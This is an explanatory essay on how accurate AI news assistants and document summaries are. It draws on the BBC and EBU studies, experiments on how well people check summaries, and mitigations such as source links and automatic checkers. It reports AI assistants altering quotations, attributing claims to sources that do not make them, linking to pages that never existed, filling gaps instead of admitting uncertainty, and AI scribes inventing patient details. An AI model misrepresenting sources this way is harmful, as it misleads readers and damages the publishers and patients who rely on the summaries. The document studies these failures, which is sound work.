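### Assistants that answer questions about the news

The BBC ran the first large test of news assistants in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. It gave ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them questions about the news. In the prompts, it told the assistants to use BBC articles where possible (Owen, 2025). BBC journalists who knew the subjects rated the answers.

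The journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers. According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), 19% of the answers that cited the BBC introduced factual errors. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article. The BBC's head of news, Deborah Turness, said AI developers were "playing with fire", Press Gazette reports.

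The 13% figure is the most useful of these for judging summaries. Anyone can check a quotation against the cited article, so the rater's opinion hardly matters. The 51% figure covers many other problems, including a poor choice of articles.

According to the BBC's account of its method, which Owen quotes, the assistants had access to a website and had to find relevant articles on it. Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy* instead describes the study as one in which the BBC gave each chatbot 100 stories to summarize and answer questions about. If that were right, the results would apply directly to supplied documents.

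The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC for a much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the four assistants the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. The questions included "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and "Who is the Pope?" The broadcasters began each question with a request to use their own reporting where possible. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own slant.

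Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue (%) | Significant sourcing issue (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |

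Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been lower, at about 34%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it credited a broadcaster or other source in a way that was wrong or impossible to verify. The EBU and BBC suggest that asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster may have led them to write phrases such as "according to CBC News" without a CBC article to support them. If so, the wording of the test caused some of the errors. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

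### Why 45% is not an error rate for summaries

A person who supplies an article already knows where the summary's information should come from, so missing links, invented web addresses and irrelevant citations don't arise in the same way. The categories overlap because one answer can have several problems. But 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy, so faulty sourcing alone can explain at most 25 of the 45 percentage points.

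Even the 20% doesn't measure faithfulness, because an answer can be inaccurate and still match its source. When CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, asked what NATO does, Copilot replied that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden hadn't yet joined. This was faithful to the 2023 CBC article it drew on, but Sweden joined in 2024. Several assistants also named Francis as pope weeks after his death, and some of these answers cited sources that had the right information.

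Results also varied widely with the subject of the question. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants had particular trouble with fast-moving stories because they combined articles from different dates. That problem could also arise when a user supplies several articles, but not when they supply only one.

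Other errors would have been just as wrong in a summary of a supplied article. The table shows some from the report and from the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to how such answers fail.

| Assistant | Cited source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | The US put tariffs on Canada and Mexico to punish them for not acting against fentanyl trafficking. | The tariffs applied to certain goods, including "fentanyl-related items". |
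| ChatGPT | The politician Jordan Bardella lacks preparation. | He lacks experience. |
| ChatGPT | Police began a new investigation while a prisoner's appeal was under way. | They reopened the investigation after his exoneration. |
| ChatGPT | A Ukrainian minister called a minerals deal "balanced and fair". | President Zelensky called it that. |
| Copilot | A politician praised NATO's security guarantees in an interview. | The guarantees are the best in modern history. |

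In each case, the assistant had an appropriate source and still changed the source's meaning. These examples are good evidence that distortions happen in news summaries, but the 20% figure combines them with outdated facts, so the frequency of distortions alone is unknown.

Quotations again come closest to a direct measure. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation's wording or attribution. The rate ranged from 4% for Copilot, which quoted least, to 20% for Gemini. Comparing the 12% with the 13% from the BBC's first study can't show whether assistants had improved, because the earlier figure was a share of quotations, not answers.

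One altered quotation came from Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. The BBC had quoted a union leader as saying that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". This would be a passable paraphrase without the quotation marks, but as a quotation it is false, and a journalist who copied it could have to print a correction.

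The assistants also rarely admitted they didn't know. They declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's first study. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled a gap with explanation where a reporter would have written that nobody yet knew the answer. An assistant summarizing an early report on a disaster could fill gaps in the same way.

Results improved somewhat between the two studies. Among answers that the BBC rated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. Failures to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. These comparisons involve only 362 and 237 answers, and the questions weren't all the same. But the first study used paid versions of at least three assistants and the second used free ones, so the real improvement may have been larger.

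The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome because they compete with the assistants for readers and want regulators to act. Their own journalists also judged how the assistants had used their work. But most of the examples are easy to check against the cited pages, which makes the study more credible than the broadcasters' interests would suggest. The publicity is less reliable. The headline of the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) puts the rate of misrepresentation at 45%, but that figure includes answers with no link, which don't necessarily misrepresent anything. TV Technology's *Major Study Finds High Levels of Mistakes in AI-Generated News Summaries* went further and reported errors in 45% of "news summaries".

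The EBU and BBC study found errors in assistants' answers in every language and every product, which makes it hard to call them isolated. Google had earlier used the phrase "isolated examples" for bizarre advice from its AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results. The EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

*Revealed* (January 2026), a study by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, instead examined which outlets the assistants draw on. It found that ChatGPT relied most on *The Guardian*, Reuters and *The Independent*. Some tools seem to have excluded the BBC after it threatened Perplexity with legal action over the use of its reporting, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. If the BBC repeated its test now, a poor answer might only show that the assistant had no access to the right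 article.

### Errors under the publisher's name

If an AI model misreports a lease, the tenant who asked for the summary suffers. A false news summary misleads readers and also damages the publisher, because readers think the publisher wrote it. Apple's false headlines appeared next to the BBC's logo and looked like ordinary alerts from the BBC's app. The BBC had written an accurate headline but still had to tell the public that Mangione was alive.

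Mistakes are also difficult to correct. A newspaper that prints a false headline knows what it printed and can correct it for the same readers. But Apple's summaries depended on which alerts had arrived on each phone, so most people probably received a unique one. The publisher couldn't see the summaries its readers received, and learned of mistakes when somebody posted a screenshot or complained.

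Assistants create similar problems when they name their sources. The answer that misreported the police investigation cited the BBC, and the journalist who rated it called the mistake unfair to the police and said it would have led to an editorial complaint. NRK, the Norwegian broadcaster, found that assistants had linked to pages on its site that never existed. It feared that readers might think it had quietly removed a story on a divisive subject. A BBC survey of British adults suggests that readers may blame the publisher for such errors even when they know that an AI model wrote the summary.

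The best protection is for readers to open the article, but summaries make that less likely. IPPR warns that people are only about half as likely to click through to a news site when an AI Overview appears, City AM reports. Some of those who don't click presumably got what they needed from a correct summary. But a wrong summary, such as "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", can satisfy readers just as well because it looks like a complete piece of news.

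## How carefully people check summaries

Most official advice on summarizing tells users to check the result. Checking protects them only if they notice a reasonably high share of the errors before relying on the summary. They may check summaries less carefully than other AI output because they have heard that summarizing is safe.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people are less watchful with summaries than with answers an AI gives from memory, so this is only a plausible guess. A direct test would plant the same errors in both and compare how many errors people caught in each. A few experiments do measure how well people check a summary against its source. The other evidence is indirect, because it comes from people reviewing other things, such as AI advice, search answers and X-rays.

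### Checking with the source on the screen

Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, showed 20 people medical notes with summaries by GPT-4 and asked them questions about the patients. Some of the summaries contained errors that the model had made. To answer questions about those errors correctly, participants had to notice that the summary disagreed with the note. They got only 12.5% of these questions right (5 of 40), compared with 75% of similar questions about summaries that doctors had verified.

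The test was deliberately hard. Each question had five options, and participants, most of whom were patients rather than clinicians, had to select every correct one. But they could usually resolve the disagreement once they saw it. For half the questions, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note, and with this help participants got 70% right. Their main difficulty was evidently finding the passage, even though a typical note had only about 300 words. They were about equally confident with and without the highlighting, so their confidence didn't indicate whether they had missed an error.

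Clinicians who are looking for errors do better, but they still miss many. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians reviewed AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays. They marked important source sentences that the summary had left out, then edited the summary. In the 38 reviews they did without computer assistance, they found 50.4% of the omissions on a list made by GPT-5. One clinician found 70%, another 63% and the third 20%. The clinicians also removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences.

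Even these figures may be too high. The clinicians marked about 33 sentences per review, more than a third of the document by the study's averages, so they would have marked many of the omissions by chance. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, so a rewritten sentence doesn't prove that anyone noticed the error in it. The clinicians were also coauthors of the study, and a busy doctor who isn't looking for omissions would probably find fewer. On the other hand, GPT-5's list is open to dispute, since only 15.2% of the sentences the clinicians marked were on it.

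### Less attention for a reliable aid

People tend to watch a machine less closely when it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on this in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that people became complacent when other tasks competed for their attention. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't stop it. People also followed wrong advice from decision aids and overlooked problems that the aids hadn't pointed out. Neither training nor instructions prevented this.

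The research is older than today's AI models, but doctors between patients and lawyers with a deadline work under conditions similar to those studied. Someone with a single summary and plenty of time may not become complacent. The finding about instructions is more troubling, because much of the official advice on AI summaries is to check them.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more recent experiment that shows how strong the effect can be when people have the evidence in front of them. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

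| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right (%) | Suggestion wrong (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Little | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderate | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Extensive | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The radiologists could have found the right answer by looking, as can a user with the source on the screen. Rating a mammogram takes more judgment than comparing two sentences, so readers of summaries may be harder to mislead. But nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. Errors in good summaries are much less frequent, so readers have less reason to become suspicious.

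Careful people can also relax and stop checking after a run of good summaries. Suppose that 5% of the summaries someone receives contain a serious error. Even if they check perfectly, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that they will find no serious errors in the first 20. With a better model that makes a serious error in 1% of summaries, the chance is 82%. In both cases, the next summary is just as likely to contain a serious error as each of the first 20 was.

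The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 44% of people who use AI chatbots trust news from them, compared with 17% of nonusers. The survey can't show whether good experiences create this trust or whether people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them. About a third of those who use chatbots for news have them summarize it.

People who trust chatbots may still check their answers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people reported double-checking chatbots' answers to a moderate degree. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they check only when something seems obviously false. A summary that changes "may" to "will" wouldn't seem obviously false, so anyone who checks only obvious errors would miss the change.

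### Rare errors are easy to miss

People also have trouble finding something that rarely appears, even when they are trying. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in well-known visual search experiments, in which participants missed a target in a picture more often when targets were rare.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern among people who label data for AI systems. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets. When 90% were targets, they gave false alarms on more than half of the other items. They seem to have favored whichever answer was usually right. Pooling several people's answers normally reduces mistakes, but it didn't help with the rare targets in that experiment because most individuals missed them.

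Errors in a good summary can be much rarer than 10%, as they were in the medical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied. If the effect extends to reading, someone checking such a note sentence by sentence would be strongly inclined to mark each sentence correct. Annotators who label whole summaries seem to do something similar when they pass summaries that are mostly right.

But *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) offers a more hopeful explanation. When targets are rare, people respond more quickly, and many of their misses are hasty responses that they correct if the experiment lets them. Readers can always go back to a summary, so slowing down might remove many of the misses. It is less likely to help with distortions, such as a dropped "may", because the reader has probably not noticed anything to correct, whereas someone who presses the wrong button in a hurry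 may realize it at once.

### Checking takes the time the summary saved

Fully checking a summary means reading the source, which is the work most people wanted the summary to save them. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took over seven minutes on average to read and absorb a simulated primary-care record. A standard appointment in England lasts ten minutes, so a doctor who spent that long checking a summary against the record during the appointment would have less than three minutes left for the patient.

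Checking a summary carefully can take longer than reading the source. The doctors who validated summaries for Kambhamettu and colleagues typically needed 10 to 25 minutes for a 150-word summary of a 300-word note. They also had to check the links between the two texts and propose corrections, so an ordinary check should be quicker. But sources are often much longer than 300 words. Farzi and colleagues point out that a lawyer choosing between two AI summaries of a deposition has to compare both with the whole transcript.

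The reward for this work is small when errors are rare. If checking a summary takes *t* minutes, a share *p* of summaries has one serious error, and the reader catches a share *d* of those errors, then:

average checking time per error caught = *t* ÷ (*p* × *d*)

If checking a summary takes seven minutes and 5% of summaries contain an error, a reader who catches every error spends 140 minutes for each one found, and a reader who misses half of them spends 280. That can be well worth it for a cancer diagnosis, but few people would do it for notes from a routine meeting.

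Official guidance on AI scribes makes the clinician's review the main safeguard, according to *Regulating the drafting fiction*. One document it examines requires the clinician to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete". Completeness is the hardest of these to confirm, since the clinician has to compare the note with everything important that happened during the visit.

Studies of AI answers with references show that people do little checking when nobody requires it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which participants pointed at or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every system tested. ChatGPT's users were the most active, pointing about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. Participants were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were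 less accurate. In a smaller study, *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 people clicked on slightly fewer search results when they also had an AI summary, but the difference was too small to prove much.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), only 13% of participants consulted no source at all during the task. This is compatible with the previous result, because a person who opens one page and ignores the next ten references still counts as having consulted a source. Participants could check by asking the chatbot more questions, opening its links or finding other pages. They most often used other pages, and many never opened the chatbot's links. Other pages may be good for checking a fact about the world, but they can't show whether a summary is faithful to a particular contract or medical record.

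People report more encouraging habits. In the Reuters Institute's survey of 27 countries, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% of people, or roughly 40% to 50% of those chatbot users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source. The true share may be lower, because people tend to overstate good habits. Chatbot users who clicked were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news, so at least some of them know they need to check.

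### Errors in AI advice and ratings

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines how clinicians in Kenya responded to AI advice during ordinary work. During visits at 16 clinics, clinicians could press a button to send their notes on the patient to GPT-4o, which suggested diagnoses, tests and treatments. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these visits from July to September 2024.

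In 917 visits (62%), the clinicians made no changes in response to the advice. The advice appeared in a separate box, so leaving the record unchanged meant not using the advice. These visits are therefore not evidence that people accept AI text without reading it. In 362 visits, clinicians continued with a potentially harmful plan although the model had given them helpful guidance.

The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations (58%) appeared at least partly in the final record. Clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice, but the comparison is probably unfair. When the researchers re-examined the cases rated as major safety concerns, they found that many were judgment calls. In most of them, the model had failed to flag a problem, such as a wrong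 treatment already in the clinician's own notes, rather than actively recommending something harmful. Such a treatment stays in the record if the clinician does nothing, whereas good advice gets there only if the clinician makes a change. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

Inattention affects summaries differently from advice. An inattentive clinician in Kenya lost the benefit of good advice but also avoided some bad advice. People use a summary or drafted note as it stands unless someone corrects it, so inattention lets every error through.

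Reviewers can also notice an error and not act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and showed the ratings to experts. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, barely more than the 17% for correct ones. About a quarter of the AI ratings were wrong, so the misses can't be explained by errors being rare. The study tested ratings rather than summaries, but someone could similarly notice that a sentence in a summary sounds odd and still paste it into an email.

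### What each kind of error leaves to see

Checking habits matter more for some errors than for others, because errors differ in what they leave for the reader to notice.

| Error | What the reader sees | What it takes to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | A name or number to look up | Searching a database |
| Unsupported insertion | A statement like any other | Searching the whole source and finding no support |
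| Distortion | A statement close to one in the source | Comparing the two passages word for word |
| Omission | Nothing | Reading the source with the purpose in mind |

Many tools now attach citations to the statements in their summaries. In ChatGPT and NotebookLM, these lead to the user's own files. As *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out, the user still has to decide whether the cited text supports the statement, and the citations don't indicate which statements are most likely to be wrong. Citations can make insertions and distortions quicker to check, but they don't help with omissions, because omitted material has no citation.

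*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) describes web searches in which an AI-written answer and an automatically extracted one both left out context that changed the meaning of the information. When the extracted answers agreed with each other, the searcher had even less reason to look further. The searcher could discover the problem only by opening the original page and noticing the missing text.

AI reviewers have trouble detecting omissions even when they have the full source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error, then tested whether AI judges scored the flawed note lower than the intact one. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.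 According to the researchers, this is because asking whether anything is missing gives the model no particular text to examine.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed text with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as objective errors. The clinicians who worked with Bedi and colleagues likewise found about half of the omissions and changed about half of the hallucinated sentences. But clinicians know what a medical text should contain, and those who worked with Bedi and colleagues also had the source and were looking for gaps. Someone who reads only the summary of an unfamiliar report has none of these advantages.

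An omission can be harder to spot if part of the missing information remains elsewhere. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their intact notes appeared in more than one place. A note can therefore omit a finding from the examination section but still refer to it in the diagnosis. A reader who remembers seeing the finding somewhere may not notice that it is missing from the examination section. The best automatic methods in the study also missed such omissions.

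### Readers who already know the source

Detection rates are likely to be highest when readers already know what the source says. They can notice an omission without rereading anything because they expect to see the missing fact. In the Melbourne study, for example, emergency doctors restored many facts that the AI scribe had left out of its drafts, so they clearly did more than glance at the drafts and sign them.

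A reader may even know enough to spot an error in the source. In the last part of the experiment by Kambhamettu and colleagues, participants read AI summaries of their own medical notes, linked to the originals. One of them found an error in the original note, which checking the summary against the note would not have revealed.

No study seems to have measured the detection rate of readers who know the source well, though, and doctors' corrections don't show how many errors they missed. Memory also fades, so a doctor who signs a note straight after the visit is much better placed to catch errors than one who signs twenty at the end of the day. The results for the most experienced radiologists suggest that expertise in the subject doesn't fully substitute for knowing the particular document. And people who know a document well have the least need for a summary of it, unless they want one for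 somebody else.

Readers without this knowledge can still focus their checking on the cases that matter most. In *When Should I Trust This?*, 38.9% of people said that a high-stakes subject prompted them to double-check a chatbot's answer. This is sensible when the stakes are obvious in advance, as with a contract for a house, but less useful when the reader has to learn the stakes from the summary. If a summary of a patient's record leaves out a penicillin allergy, a doctor about to prescribe an antibiotic may think the case is routine and not open the record.

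## How many errors remain after checking, and what lowers the number

Someone who relies on a summary is exposed only to the errors that survive checking. If a share *p* of the statements is wrong and the reader catches a share *d* of the wrong ones, then:

remaining errors = *p* × (1 − *d*)

Working from a supplied text is supposed to lower *p*. But it leaves fewer errors than having a model answer from memory only if *p* × (1 − *d*) is also lower, which depends on how carefully people check each kind of output.

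An example with invented numbers shows how the order can reverse. Suppose that 20% of the statements in answers from memory are wrong, and that a wary reader catches 80% of those errors, which leaves 4%. In summaries only 5% of statements are wrong, but a trusting reader catches just 10% of the errors, which leaves 4.5%. The order flips at a detection rate of 20%, so a reader who catches more than a fifth of the errors in the summary is better off with the summary. In general, with *m* for memory and *s* for summary, summarizing leaves fewer errors if:

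*d*ₛ > 1 − *p*ₘ(1 − *d*ₘ) ÷ *p*ₛ

The reversal happens only if readers catch more than 75% of the errors in the answers from memory. If they caught less than that, more than 5% of the statements would still be wrong, and even an unchecked summary would have a lower error rate. Few people in the studies of checking came close to 75%. But that threshold depends on the gap between the two error rates. If 8% of statements from memory were wrong instead of 20%, it would fall to 37.5%, which an ordinary careful reader might reach. Models answer some subjects from memory much better than others, so no single comparison holds for all subjects.

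Both sides of the comparison also have to include the same errors. If half of a summary's errors are omissions and the reader checks only the statements in the summary, *d* can't exceed 50%, however careful the reader is.

### A clinic's remaining errors

The number of summaries and the seriousness of their errors matter as much as the rate. For *N* summaries a day, of which a share *p* has an error and a share *s* of those errors matters:

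serious errors left per day = *N* × *p* × *s* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose a clinic's doctors sign 100 AI-drafted notes a day. In the California pilot by Taylor and colleagues, 5.3% of the rated notes had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. That figure already combines *p* and *s*, so the clinic would get about five drafts with such an error a day.

The value of *d* is much less certain. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of AI scribes in use have mostly measured time and workload, not whether clinicians catch the errors. The nearest evidence for a low value comes from AI-drafted replies to patients. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports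 that between 13 and 15 doctors failed to fix the errors adequately, which implies a detection rate of 25% to 35%. Doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error, yet 75% of participants considered the drafts safe.

*For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This reduction of about 88% is a high estimate of how much checking helps. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, so its errors are probably easier to notice than a plausible invention in a summary.

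| Serious errors caught | Left per day | Left in 250 working days |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25% (lowest figure for draft replies) | 4.0 | about 990 |
| 50% (illustrative middle value) | 2.7 | about 660 |
| 88% (speech-recognition notes) | 0.6 | about 160 |

These figures count notes with a potentially dangerous error. Such a note won't necessarily injure a patient, because a later reader may spot the error or it may never affect treatment. The starting rate may be too low, since it includes only errors that the doctors noticed. Even so, the clinic's total varies sixfold with *d* alone.

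Doctors in the same clinic may also have very different detection rates. In the California pilot, the average share of a draft's words that a doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Doctors left 14.9% of notes entirely unedited, but this alone is weak evidence of poor checking, because about two-thirds of the rated notes had no reported error. *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026) surveyed a group that included 141 British family doctors who use such tools. Of these doctors, 41% said they corrected nearly all the notes and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. About half considered the errors minor or insignificant, so for them *s* was low.

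### Fewer errors in the draft

One way to lower *p* is to have the model copy out the relevant passages before it summarizes, as Anthropic recommends for long documents. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) describes one such procedure. The model splits the document into sentences, copies the most important ones exactly (14 if the document has more than 60 sentences), and then writes the summary.

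The direct evidence for this method is limited. *VeriCite* (2025) tested a system that answers questions from retrieved passages, and found that answers became much less correct without the step that selects supporting evidence. Removing the step that drafts a first answer also made the results substantially worse. The researchers attribute both effects to less complete answers, so the experiment doesn't show that selecting evidence prevents invented claims. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) found that repeating one or two key sentences of a scientific abstract in the prompt brought the summary's wording closer to the abstract's. That is encouraging, but similar wording can still hide a change in meaning, as when a summary drops a single "may".

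Errors rose sharply when Asgari and colleagues had a model extract facts before writing a medical note, possibly because the model put the facts in its own words and could get them wrong before it started the note. Exact quotations are safer in this respect because an ordinary text search can confirm that each one is in the source.

A user can also use the quotations alone as the summary. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that summaries made of sentences from the source are less prone to hallucination than paraphrases. For the footbridge report, such a summary would keep the engineer's "may have weakened them", but it could still leave out the limit of ten people and would be less pleasant to read.

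Narrower requests help when they name the error to avoid or the fact the reader needs. Du and colleagues found that an instruction to keep hedged statements hedged worked fairly well, while Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy in general mostly backfired. A request for a particular fact should also allow the answer "not mentioned".

Shorter sources seem to reduce omissions more than inventions. Bedi and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B summarize five kinds of medical text and used GPT-5 to label the errors.

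| Source | Average sentences | Source length ÷ summary length | Summary sentences without support (%) | Source sentences important but missing (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| Conversations with doctors | 52 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Hospital stays | 115 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 48.6 |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 12.9 | 4.4 | 43.5 |
| Records for discharge summaries | 359 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 61.0 |

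The texts differ in more than length, and a summary a tenth as long as its source could hardly include everything GPT-5 called important. The omissions may come as much from heavy compression as from long sources. A user can shorten the source by supplying one chapter at a time, and reduce the compression by accepting a longer summary. But splitting a document is risky if its chapters depend on each other. The baker who supplied only the termination clause of her lease might leave out the definition of "Rent".

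Templates need not require information that the source may not contain. In the census by Fox and colleagues, AI scribes often filled gaps with invented details. One patient gave his name as John Smith, and the note described "a 32-year-old woman". Another said that the pain "started yesterday", and the note gave the onset as mid-morning on August 9, 2026, based on the day the researchers ran the test. The only errors in about a fifth of the faulty notes were invented identities and dates, so leaving those fields blank, or filling them from the patient's record, might have prevented all the errors in up to that many notes. The share could be lower, because nobody tested whether the scribes would leave a field blank.

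### Links from a statement to its source

Links raise *d* by helping readers find the passage behind a statement more quickly. In the experiment by Kambhamettu and colleagues, highlighting the matching passage cut the share of errors that people missed from 87.5% to 30%, if correct answers are a fair measure of detection. Participants also took 1.8 minutes on average to answer instead of 2.9. When the summaries were correct, links still saved about a minute per question.

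GPT-4 created the links itself, and medical experts checked 159 of them. They found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Most of the wrong links came from errors in the summary, so a link that leads to an unrelated passage can be a sign that the summary is wrong. The tool could also highlight every source passage that the summary drew on. A reader could then look through the unmarked passages for omissions, but the experiment didn't test this.

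Exact supporting passages are better than a rough pointer for checking a summary. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people judged a model's answers with exact supporting passages, loosely related passages, or none. They rated the exact passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness. Without adequate passages, they often searched for keywords instead, which easily misses distortions. The ratings reflect people's preferences and don't measure how many errors they caught.

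Links do nothing for a reader who ignores them, and they might even make that reader more trusting. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that sources could reduce overreliance if people open them, or increase it if people take their presence as a sign of credibility. The evidence that most people don't open them is fairly consistent:

- In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people checked the citations in fewer than 10% of cases.
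- Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had asked their participants, 12 students, to evaluate the accuracy of the answers, and the students still rarely clicked on the references.
- In the survey in *When Should I Trust This?*, 14 of 1,000 people said they always verified a chatbot's answers, and 39 said they never did.

The evidence on trust is weaker. *When Should I Trust This?* cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in their own answers and seemed to make the AI more credible. People who verified the sources became better at deciding when to rely on the AI, but they still sometimes relied on it too much. In *Citations and Trust*, people who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Skeptical people may check more, so this doesn't prove that checking lowers trust.

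For *When Should I Trust This?*, 5,151 American adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, with source icons, some indication of confidence, both or neither. Source icons didn't raise trust significantly compared with a plain answer. The screenshots had no working links, so the experiment measured first impressions and couldn't show whether people would check the sources.

Its results for confidence labels are more worrying. Marking an answer as high instead of low confidence raised people's rating of its accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. The difference between right answers (3.78) and wrong ones (3.63) was about the same, although one wrong answer gave five times the usual starting dose of a blood-pressure drug. A high-confidence label on a summary that contains errors could therefore lower *d*.

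### Automatic checkers and sample reviews

An automatic checker compares a summary with its source and marks doubtful statements, so the reader can look at those first. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to decide whether a document supports a claim and explain why. During training, they rewarded explanations that helped a weaker model reach the right verdict.

The claim checker FaithLens had an average macro-F1 score of 86.4 on 12 collections of labeled claims, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims and falls with both missed errors and false alarms. The two differ mainly in cost, since checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. FaithLens gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so it doesn't separate harmless additions from dangerous ones, and it can't find omissions.

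To see roughly what a score of 86 could mean in use, suppose a checker catches 86% of wrong statements but also flags 14% of correct ones. Among 1,000 statements with 50 errors, it would flag 43 errors and 133 correct statements. A reader who examined only the flagged statements would look at 176 instead of 1,000, and could reduce the errors from 50 to 7. But three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms, so the reader might stop taking them seriously.

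Bedi and colleagues designed their checker, CARE, to limit how many errors go unflagged. It uses labeled examples to set thresholds that are meant to leave an unsupported sentence unflagged in no more than 15% of documents. In tests, it flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. For omissions, it marked source sentences that seemed important but were missing from the summary, and it caught about 90% of those that GPT-5 had identified. This meant marking less than a third of the source in short documents, but 62% to 72% in the three longer types of document, where the reader might as well read the whole source.

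Three clinicians tried CARE in 37 reviews. Together, the clinicians and the flags identified 79.0% of the omissions, compared with 50.4% in reviews without CARE, and a review still took about 11 minutes. But flags lower the number of remaining errors only if the reader acts on them, and this apparently large gain in *d* may not have improved the final summaries. An automatic check found similar reductions in omissions with and without CARE, and the clinicians edited flagged inventions about as often as unflagged ones.

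Checkers find omissions more reliably if they first list the facts in the source and then look for each one in the summary. In their study of AI judges, Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this method on medical notes. One caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. The other caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both improved on rewording the question or taking a vote among several judgments, which had not produced usable detection, but they missed most of the notes with omissions.

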